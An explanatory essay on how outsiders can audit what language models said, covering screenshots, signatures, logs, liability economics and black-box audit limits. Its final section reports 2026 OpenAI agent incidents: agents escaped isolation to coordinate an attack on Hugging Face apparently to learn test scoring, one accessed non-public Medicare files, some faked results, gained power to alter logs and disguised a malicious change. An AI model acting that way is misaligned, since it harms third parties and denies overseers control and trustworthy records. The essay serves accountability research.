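# AI accountability and safety: how third parties can audit what language models said

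## What an audit of a model's output has to show

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, and a chatbot is a language model set up to answer questions. Most people use chatbots over the internet, with a company, the provider, running the model on its own computers and sending back the answers. Other businesses build on the provider's model. For example, a pharmacy can offer an assistant under its own name that passes each question to the provider and shows the customer the answer.

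When an answer does harm, someone may have to account for it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, uses the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. A court or a regulator is such a forum. It needs better evidence than the provider's own word, and an audit is meant to supply it. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, define auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and reporting the result to those with a stake in it. They note that earlier AI audits mostly checked whether a particular application, such as a recruitment tool, met the requirements of its sector. A dispute over harm instead starts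 from a single answer that someone says a model gave on a certain day.

### The disputed dose

In a hypothetical case, a man taking 10 milligrams of a heart medicine a day asks a chatbot why he still feels unwell. By his account, the chatbot advises him to double the dose. He does so, collapses, and spends a week in hospital. His lawyer sends the provider a screenshot of the conversation, and the provider replies that its service never sent that answer. Real claims resemble this one. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, in IBTimes UK, covers a lawsuit in which a family alleges that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day schedule for cutting an epilepsy drug to zero. The allegation is contested and still unproven.

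The man and the provider seem to disagree about one thing, but their dispute contains four questions:

1. Origin: did the provider's service send these words?
2. Completeness: does the record include everything that shaped the answer, such as earlier turns and instructions the user never saw?
3. Model: which model, under which settings, produced the answer?
4. Frequency: how often does the service answer this way?

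Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Suppose the service did send the words. An hour earlier, the man may have written that his doctor had already raised the dose to 20 milligrams, or that he wanted dialogue for a novel, and either would change how the advice reads. The model may also have received text that he never saw, because a business that builds on a model normally places its own instructions, the system prompt, ahead of the customer's first message. Users can add standing instructions too. OpenAI explains in *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* that these apply to all of a user's chats, but that people who view a shared link to a conversation do not see them.

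A model's name and the date of a response are not enough to identify exactly what was running. Facchini had models from five providers play venture investor, deciding how much to put into startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in all. A year after the first round, the providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn another from the access route that the audit used. The fourth still ran under the same name, but the extra money it gave to graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of the original amount. Facchini calls this version drift, in which the provider changes the infrastructure, the safety filters or the default settings but keeps the same identifier. Nothing in the response shows the change. This result covers one surviving model in one setting, so it does not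 show how often drift occurs.

Auditing a model's output becomes even harder once the company retires the model. The parents of a 19-year-old sued over ChatGPT's alleged advice on combining drugs, and an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the exchanges took place on an earlier version that is no longer available, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Outside researchers therefore cannot ask that version the same question again.

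Measuring how often a model gives a dangerous answer requires asking the same question many times, because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random and its answers can vary. Suppose the dangerous answer comes up once in 1,000 tries. A researcher who asks 100 times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it even once (1 − 0.999^100), yet a service that receives the question a million times would give that answer about 1,000 times. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the researcher would need about 3,000 tries without a dangerous answer. The rate also applies only to one model with one group of settings, so the researcher has to know which model was answering.

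Different third parties will care about different questions. The injured man's claim depends first on origin and completeness, though a court deciding whether the product was defective will probably also want the frequency. A regulator may care about little besides frequency.

Doctors ran into all four in a real case. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. His doctors had no access to the conversation log, but they estimated from the dates that he had used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide, with no specific health warning.

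That makes the patient's account more believable, but it does not show what he read. The doctors wrote that they would never know for certain, since each response is unique and builds on earlier inputs. They thought the original suggestion was likely about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. If so, any judgment of the response depends on the missing context. Their single repetition showed that the service could mention bromide, but not how often it did.

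### Who holds a copy

The user has what is on the screen and can usually save it. On ChatGPT, the user can create a shared link, which opens a page on OpenAI's site that displays the conversation. This is better evidence of origin than a screenshot because the words come from the provider's server. But according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the link may cover a single response instead of the whole conversation. A link from a personal account shows only what was there when the user created or last updated it, and the user can delete the link at any time.

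A ChatGPT user can export their chat history. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the download contains the conversations as JSON files and a viewer for reading them, but cannot restore chats the user has already deleted. JSON is plain text, so anyone can change "10" to "20" in it with a text editor.

The provider's log could be the fullest record, with the hidden instructions, the exact model and the settings, but it may not be kept for long. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that abuse-monitoring logs for its API (the channel through which other companies' software calls the model) may contain prompts and responses, and that it keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law requires. If the man needs six weeks to recover and find a lawyer, such a log may be gone. Some business customers choose zero data retention, under which the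 provider may hold no record of the content at all. OpenAI states in *Our commitment to zero data retention* that it will still retain images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, but this exception would not cover a text about heart medicine. The provider could then truthfully reply that it has nothing to compare with the screenshot.

If the man used his pharmacy's assistant, the pharmacy also holds a record of the exchange. Its software wrote the system prompt, forwarded his question and received the answer, and may have shortened or reworded that answer before he saw it. Once the provider's log expires, the pharmacy's database could hold the only copy. The pharmacy may itself be liable, so it is hardly neutral. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues considered it an open question how to divide responsibility between providers and the developers who build on their models.

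### Why a screenshot settles none of the four questions

A screenshot cannot establish where an output came from, because any ordinary desktop browser lets a user edit the text of a page before capturing it. It also cannot establish that the record is complete, because it shows only what fit on the screen. It includes at most the model's public name, which leaves the version and settings unknown. Because it records only one answer, it gives almost no evidence of how often the model answers that way.

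Courts had to decide whether screenshots of messages were authentic before chatbots were common. In *Edwards, Jr. v. Junior State of America Foundation* (2021), a discrimination suit that rested on racist Facebook messages, the plaintiffs offered screenshots because the student who had supposedly received the messages had permanently deleted his account. The defendant's forensic expert said it was "incredibly easy to create fake Facebook conversations using online tools", and the plaintiffs did not dispute this. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas held that the screenshots proved only that the student had taken a screenshot of what appeared to be Facebook messages. To authenticate the messages, the plaintiffs needed the native files, which come from the application itself and include the metadata. The court excluded all evidence of the exchange.

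The court imposed the exclusion because the plaintiffs had failed to preserve the originals, so the ruling is not a general ban on screenshots. Delfino's *Litigation Strategies for Deepfake Evidence* sets out the general test in US federal courts, which is fairly modest. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what that party claims. The man's own testimony might be enough to get his screenshot before a jury, which would still have to decide whether to believe him.

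A screenshot can be enough when nobody disputes it. A passenger in Canada relied on an airline chatbot's statement that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and kept a screenshot. An airline representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, including interest and fees. The airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, but the tribunal did not need any. Unlike the man with the heart medicine, the passenger had the company's admission that its chatbot produced the words, and the airline is responsible for whatever its website tells customers.

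*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models weigh text from different sources, separates claimed provenance, which is the origin stated in the text, from authenticated provenance, which someone has established by means outside the text. It argues that if either of two writers could have produced the same transcript, no reader can tell from the transcript which one did. To tell them apart, a reader needs a tag that only one of them could make.

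The provider can falsify its log just as the man can falsify his screenshot. The risk that an employee will testify is a real deterrent to a company doctoring its records. But a judge who has only the screenshot and the log is comparing two texts, each controlled by an interested party. A recording of the encrypted web connection would not settle the dispute, because the user can forge that too, for a reason explained in the discussion of TLSNotary.

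### Fingerprints, signatures and sealed values

Cryptography offers four tools for making such tags. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if any character does. If the man's copy of the answer and the provider's copy have the same hash, they are the same text. If someone has changed "10 milligrams" to "20 milligrams" in one copy, the hashes will differ. A hash does not show who wrote the text, since anyone can compute one.

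A digital signature connects a text to a key holder. The provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. If the provider had signed the answer when it sent it, the man could not have altered a word without invalidating the signature, and the provider could not plausibly deny the answer unless it claimed that someone had stolen its key.

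A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A hash of the answer alone could reveal it, because anyone who suspects that the answer was "Yes, take 20 milligrams" can hash that sentence and compare. So the provider adds a long random number r and publishes H(r, answer), where H is the hash function. Later it discloses r and the answer, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the provider had published such a value for its log on the evening of the conversation, it could not later substitute a milder answer unnoticed, though it could still have logged a false answer that evening.

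An attestation is a signed statement that something took place. *AEX* (2026) proposes a scheme for language-model APIs in which an issuer signs the link between a commitment to the request and a commitment to the output. For the man, this would tie the advice to the question he asked, so that nobody could pair it with a different one. The scheme can also cover a chain of signed changes made along the way, which would matter if the pharmacy had reworded the answer. The paper presents this as a narrower claim than proof of exactly which model ran. Any attestation is only as trustworthy as its signer, because a provider can sign a false statement.

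### Getting evidence without the provider's goodwill

In the disputed case, the provider has the best records and a good reason to withhold them. Researchers can instead put questions to the service and count the answers, as Facchini did, or a witness can take part in a session and vouch for what the server sent. Neither method needs the provider's consent in the individual case. But tests show only how the service behaves on the day of the test, and a witness has to be present during the conversation, so neither method can show what the man was told when he asked his question alone months ago.

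The law can instead compel the provider to produce evidence. A court can order disclosure, as one did for twenty million chat logs in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI. A court or tribunal can also draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that evidence a party did not provide would not have helped it. The Civil Resolution Tribunal did this in the Air Canada case when the airline offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and it accepted the passenger's figure of $380 per flight. Legal compulsion can recover past outputs, which outside testing cannot, but it requires a lawsuit or an investigation and yields only the records the provider kept, in the form it kept them.

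A provider can also adopt a mechanism that it cannot later withhold in individual cases, such as automatically signing every answer. It signs each answer before anyone knows whether that answer will cause harm, and by the time the harm is known, the user already has the signed copy. Even if the provider stops signing future answers, it cannot take back the signatures it has already issued. By contrast, a company that only keeps a log can decide whether to look in it after a complaint arrives.

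The provider still has to adopt such a mechanism, whether the pressure comes from customers, competitors or legislators. Facchini wants every API response to identify the version of the model that generated it. An unsigned version label would still be only the provider's claim, but it would be specific and made before any dispute. A published policy on notice periods for model changes is weaker. Providers can edit it at any time, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had not given the notice it promised.

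## The argument that safety depends on accountability

A provider decides how much to spend on preventing answers like the one about the heart medicine. It can pay pharmacists to test the model, add a filter that blocks advice on doses, or delay a release until it has finished testing. The provider pays for all of this, while the person who follows bad advice bears most of the harm. If the law makes the provider pay for the harm, the provider has a financial reason to prevent it. But the provider will have to pay only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the provider's model and proves the connection to a court or a regulator. That proof requires records that people outside the company can check, so a model's safety depends partly on who can get those records.

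This reasoning predates chatbots. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell modeled accidents in general and concluded that liability does not reduce risk by the right amount, because a company might not be sued or might be unable to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that people who expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause may take less care. With chatbots, weak evidence probably makes a lawsuit less likely, since a lawyer has little reason to take a case that rests on a screenshot the provider disputes.

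### When a precaution pays

Let c be the cost of a precaution and H the size of the harm it guards against. Let d be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of that harm, and let a be the chance that, if the harm happens, someone proves it against the provider. Without the precaution, the harm has some probability p, and the provider expects to pay a·p·H. With the precaution, it expects to pay a·(p − d)·H. The difference is a·d·H, so a provider that looks only at money buys the precaution when

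c < a·d·H

For society as a whole, *a* does not matter, because an injury is just as bad when nobody can prove what caused it. The precaution is worth taking whenever *c* < *d*·*H*.

Suppose a $1 million precaution cuts the chance of a $100 million harm by 3 percentage points. It prevents $3 million of expected harm, so society gains a net $2 million. The provider saves only a × $3 million, which exceeds the $1 million cost only if a is greater than one third. If a is lower, a provider that cares only about money will skip a precaution worth three times its cost.

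The chance a is the product of several chances, so it can be low even when none of them is very low. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 80 percent of victims realise that a chatbot's answer contributed to their injury, that 90 percent of those can tell which company's model produced it, and that 40 percent of those can prove it. The product is 0.288, which is under one third, so the provider does not buy the precaution. If better records raised the last figure from 40 to 60 percent, a would rise to 0.432. The precaution would then save the provider about $1.3 million, so the provider would buy it, even though the model and the law on damages had not changed.

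A court could also make up for weak evidence by awarding higher damages. With a at 0.288, damages of about 3.5 times the harm would bring the provider's expected saving back to the full $3 million. But to set that multiple, the court would have to know how many victims never prove their case, and nobody counts them. Higher damages also have no effect where a is zero. For small harms, a can be close to zero even with perfect evidence, because most people would not go to a tribunal for a sum like the $812.02 recovered by the passenger who sued Air Canada.

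Raising *a* makes people safer only if the evidence lets courts tell real answers from forged ones. If courts believed every screenshot, the provider would also have to pay for forged answers, which no filter can prevent. Paying for forgeries would make the service more expensive to run without giving the provider any reason to make it safer. A provider with a good model would therefore also benefit from reliable records.

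### Evidence from other industries

The formula assumes that companies respond to expected payments. Real companies also worry about customers, staff and the press, and this may matter more. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) quotes a claim by Brian Fitzpatrick, who has written on class actions, that several empirical studies found that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money does. One of the works behind that claim, by Karpoff and Lott (1993), concerns companies that committed criminal fraud, which is quite different from selling a product that gives dangerous advice. Ramakrishnan also cites Reynolds (2016), who found evidence that private lawyers' investigations helped start car recalls.

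Both findings concern steps toward safety, one being a company's fear for its reputation and the other the start of a recall. Neither shows how many injuries were prevented, so they support the mechanism better than any estimate of its size. They do suggest that a lawsuit can matter because of the information it reveals, even if the damages are modest. Ramakrishnan notes that this depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the company was careless, which gives them a reason to investigate its testing and internal arguments, whereas under strict liability the company pays whether or not it was careless, so the injured person has less reason to look.

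Advocates of outside checks often cite the tobacco industry. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) recounts that cigarette companies had data showing that their products were harmful, hid it, and made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years. In the terms used above, *H* was enormous and concealment helped to keep *a* low. This history cannot show how much harm earlier disclosure would have prevented, but it does show that a company can withhold decisive evidence for decades when nobody outside can check its account.

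### Faults the provider has not found

All of this assumes that the provider knows about the risk and is deciding whether to pay for a fix. Anderljung and colleagues give another reason for letting outsiders in, which is that even well-intentioned developers miss things. A language model can receive practically any text, its inner workings are hard to understand, and no company employs experts in every field that its users ask about. A cardiac pharmacist might think to ask what the chatbot recommends when a patient on 10 milligrams still feels unwell, while a team of software engineers might not. Developers may also prefer not to look very hard, because they have to deal with any fault they find.

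Some faults appear only when a model is in use. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users discovered many model capabilities after release, for instance by finding new ways to word a request or by connecting the model to other software. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) similarly argue for monitoring models after release, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026's finding that systems often do well in controlled tests and then behave unpredictably in the real world. Records of real conversations can therefore contain failures that no tester thought of, and an outside researcher who can only send test questions will not see them.

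Outside scrutiny can also fail. Anderljung and colleagues cite the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose external auditors did not uncover and report its fraud, partly because they were not independent of its management. For language models, they want the developer to give up some control over who audits the models, what the auditors are paid, which questions they may ask, what access they get, and what happens to the results. Control over access alone lets the developer veto an audit in practice.

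Most developers still have that veto over much of the testing. Ramakrishnan writes that the independent organisations that test frontier models depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, which gives them a strong incentive not to upset the developers. Former employees of the developers founded many of these organisations, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that a good number of these founders still hold shares or options in the companies they now check. Their findings may still be right, but a published audit is weaker evidence if the developer could have prevented it, particularly when it is favourable.

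Scrutiny also needs consequences if it is to improve safety. When a researcher finds that a chatbot doubles doses of heart medicine, no one is safer until the provider changes the model. The provider may have no reason to hurry unless a regulator, a court or its customers can make delay expensive.

### Harms larger than the company

A company cannot pay out more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this problem in detail. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability the same as one that would create $30,000. In Shavell's corporate example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility cannot lose more than $100 million.

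When a provider's assets are smaller than H, they replace H in the condition. If the provider with the $1 million precaution owns only $30 million, it can save at most 0.03 × $30 million, or $900,000, so it will not buy the precaution even if a is 1 and every victim has a perfect transcript.

The choice of liability rule can help somewhat. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care is not liable, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. Suppose the precaution reduces the risk from 5 percent to 2 percent, and a court would count it as proper care. Under negligence, the precaution saves the $30 million company an expected payment of a × 5 percent × $30 million, or up to $1.5 million, so the company will buy it if a exceeds two thirds. Shavell proves that, in general, companies under negligence start taking proper care once their assets reach some level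 below the harm they might cause.

Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule for AI developers because of this result, and gives an example with a $200 billion catastrophe, a developer worth $5 billion and three possible safety regimes. The table adds each regime's total cost, first counting all of the harm and then counting only what the developer could lose under strict liability with certain proof.

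| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the basic one is best for the developer. If a court treats the advanced regime as reasonable care, negligence liability gives the developer a reason to adopt it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than the $60 million it would expect to pay under the basic regime. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on his own figures that incentive is too weak for a developer that only minimises its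 expected costs. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, twice what the developer would expect to lose if it took no precautions.

He also describes how liability might make things worse. A developer awaiting judgment for a harm it caused and cannot pay for has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new product in the hope of earning enough to survive.

One of several remedies Shavell considers is for the state to require companies to buy insurance, so that the premium reflects the full expected harm. This works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it cannot, the company may become less careful, because it no longer has even its own assets at risk. An insurer that covers a chatbot would therefore need much the same records as a court. Shavell (2005) adds, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, that requiring insurance or a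 minimum level of assets may undesirably keep out some companies with little money.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes that developers pay for the risk of such catastrophes when they cause smaller accidents, through punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss. Take the $5 billion developer again, and assume that the fault behind the $200 billion catastrophe would also cause 100 minor accidents for every catastrophe. The catastrophe would leave $195 billion unpaid. Dividing that sum among the minor accidents adds $1.95 billion to each award, which the developer can pay and therefore has reason to avoid.

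If there are only 10 minor accidents for each catastrophe, the extra award is $19.5 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again. Weil accepts this limit in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where he says his approach can deter large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones accompany them. His approach also makes evidence about minor accidents very valuable, and those are probably the easiest accidents for a provider to hide.

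How much this objection matters depends on the harm. A large provider can pay for many hospital stays, so the disputed dose is well within the range of harms where liability can work. Liability is a poor safeguard against an attack on a power grid, however good the records are.

### What outputs do not reveal

A complete and signed set of transcripts would show what a model said but not why. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "black-box access" to mean that an auditor can only choose inputs and observe outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Black-box tests therefore cannot reliably find failures that ordinary test questions do not set off, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer that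 knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Anderljung and colleagues give the comparable example of Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them.

Outputs also do not show which part of the system was responsible for a result. A chatbot normally consists of a model and filters around it. If the chatbot refuses to give a dangerous dose, the model may have learned to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the model's answer. An auditor who sees only the refusal cannot tell how close the system came to failing.

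Casper and colleagues recommend two other kinds of access. White-box access covers the model itself, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and lets the auditor train the model further to see whether harmful abilities surface. Outside-the-box access covers how the model was developed and is used: training data, documentation, details of the deployment and the results of internal tests. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, also want audits of the whole development process, and compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where nobody can tell from the finished product alone whether it is safe. Google, by contrast, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call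 that claim unsubstantiated.

They are right about what it takes to show that a model is safe. But a claim for damages usually has to show something narrower, that a particular answer reached a particular person and caused a particular injury, and examining the weights would not prove that. The man with the heart medicine needs the transcript, even if a laboratory could explain every number in the model. To show carelessness, he may also need the internal test results, which transcripts cannot replace. The provider's log falls between the two, because it can hold details of the setup that a black-box tester cannot see.

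Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence cases that could reduce how much evidence an injured person needs from inside the company. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for instance by actively encouraging a user to commit suicide, the injured side should reach the jury without further proof that the developer was careless. He draws on similar rules for defective products. The transcript would matter more under this doctrine, because a person who could prove what the model said would have much less left to prove. The provider would therefore have more reason to dispute that the model said it.

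### Why a provider might keep fewer records

If records help people to sue, a provider has an incentive to keep fewer of them. Suppose the $100 million harm has a 5 percent chance of happening, and keeping full logs would raise a from 0.2 to 0.6. The provider's expected payment would then rise from $1 million to $3 million. Deleting the logs would save it $2 million in expected payments, which is more than the cost of the precaution that would have prevented much of the harm.

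Ramakrishnan also expects any form of liability for compensation to discourage developers from investigating harms they may have caused and from disclosing what they find. This is true of every industry, but it especially worries him in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that build the models. Society relies on those companies to find dangers that nobody yet understands well, such as a model that evades human control.

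The law can also penalize parties for missing evidence. A court can presume against a party that withholds evidence, as the EU's new Product Liability Directive provides. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider several options that go further. A developer that loses a case would pay extra damages if it had not found and disclosed the incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. The same would apply if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for the same omission. He doubts that any of this would fully offset the incentive not to know.

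Rules that punish missing records are hard to apply to chatbot logs because providers have legitimate reasons to delete them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a provider that erases these conversations after 30 days may be protecting their privacy. A court cannot easily tell whether the provider was protecting its users or itself. A written retention schedule, set before any dispute and applied to every conversation, would at least show that the provider did not single out conversations that could embarrass it. Giving users a signed copy of each answer when they receive it further reduces the conflict between privacy and keeping evidence, because the provider can delete its own log while the user keeps the evidence and decides whether to use it.

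### Rules before release

Lawsuits come after the injury, and some people would rather the state stop unsafe models from reaching the public. Percy and d'Avila Garcez expect licensing of suppliers, certification of models, independent safety bodies and incident reporting to do more than audits of the businesses that build on a provider's API. They argue that the largest risks are now in the underlying models, which those businesses barely understand and cannot change. In the pharmacy case, an inspector who visited only the pharmacy would find a system prompt and a contract, but not the cause of the bad advice. However, Percy and d'Avila Garcez do not compare licensing with liability, and they also want continuous monitoring after release.

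*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that decide between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit, and what each system costs to run. For language models, some of these factors favour liability and others favour regulation. Providers know far more about their models than any government does, which favours liability, since a regulator that does not understand a risk may write the wrong rule. Catastrophes that exceed a company's assets favour regulation, as do small harms spread over many people who will never sue. Liability can cost less to run because courts deal only with the cases that go wrong, while a licensing authority has to examine every model it covers, but a single complex lawsuit can be very expensive.

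Scholars of AI liability disagree about whether liability or regulation should lead. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave liability a supporting role, to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be central because it directly addresses the core policy problem. His wider framework, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines, combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements, themselves rules set in advance, that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

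Ramakrishnan has since moved further from Weil's position. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In his 2026 article he writes that they are now emerging, and that independent parties urgently need legal power to check developers' work before the risks cause harm. His argument is persuasive for harms that no company could pay for, but weaker for harms such as a model stating a wrong dose, which an examiner could easily miss among millions of possible questions and a court can deal with afterwards.

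Regulators who license models would still need evidence of what those models say. An authority could make record-keeping a condition of the licence, which would remove much of the provider's temptation to delete records. But it would approve a particular model with particular safeguards, and the provider could later change either under the same name, as Facchini's repeated tests showed. Unless the authority can check which model is answering the public, its approval covers only the version it examined.

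## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and what outsiders could learn

An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running commands and opening web pages until it finishes or uses up its budget. When an agent does damage, investigators need the text that went into the model and the text that came out, much as they would for a chatbot's answer. As with a chatbot, the company that runs the agent holds this evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to explain two incidents in which its agents got into other organisations' systems.

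### Who knew what, and when

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI. Both are nonprofits. They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

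The other incident happened earlier, in June, but took longer to emerge. An agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | | An agent opens non-public files |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI investigates agents' misuse of an internal system and replaces it | |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
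| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents probably did it | |
| 29 July | OpenAI and METR agree on an outside investigation | |
| August | | OpenAI learns of the access |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports | |
| 10 September | | OpenAI tells the Australian government |

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives 20 July as the date it learned that its agents were responsible, so Hugging Face knew about the break-in first. A victim's records can show when an intruder arrived and left, but only the agents' transcripts could show what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI put the last meaningful attack on 13 July, the same day Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders, and the transcripts are consistent with both accounts.

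Other facts became public only when OpenAI chose to release them. One of the investigators recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that their work began a week before OpenAI revealed key details in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the government twelve weeks after the access. By then it had known for between ten days and six weeks, depending on when in August it found out.

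California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, SB 53, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents carried out during an evaluation. Goyal, Cen and Ho explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that developers must report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

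### What METR could see

The agreement of 29 July limited the investigation to seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempt to conceal their actions and any collaboration between them. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. They also did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour.

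OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, from 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation covered neither of these, nor the Medicare access, which took place eight days before the period began.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the three investigators generous access. They spent six days at the company over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They read transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

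The investigators could not query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was probably a reasonable precaution, but it left the investigators with a fixed set of transcripts. They could not rerun the test to see how often the model would behave this way, or whether it would do something worse under other conditions.

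### Who chose the records

The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems directly, and OpenAI decided what to hand over. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit from agents that had used the main message board. Excluding duplicates, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

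To check how complete this larger set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Comparing the two records is a good way to find accidental gaps, but it is less reliable for detecting deliberate deletion, because OpenAI supplied both records and could have removed an agent from each. The investigators found no sign of this, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

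Some evidence had disappeared before anyone suspected an attack. OpenAI said that replacing its misused internal system on 6 July erased the messages agents had left there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. They had to rely on OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

Agents had also faked results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, so those transcripts did not show what the computer had actually done. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The copy of the message board may also be inaccurate, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents did so to any important extent. A provider's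 log can thus be unreliable even if every employee is honest, because the model under investigation may be able to alter it.

Most transcripts were also too long for a person to read, so the investigators had AI assistants read them. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

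### What METR could publish

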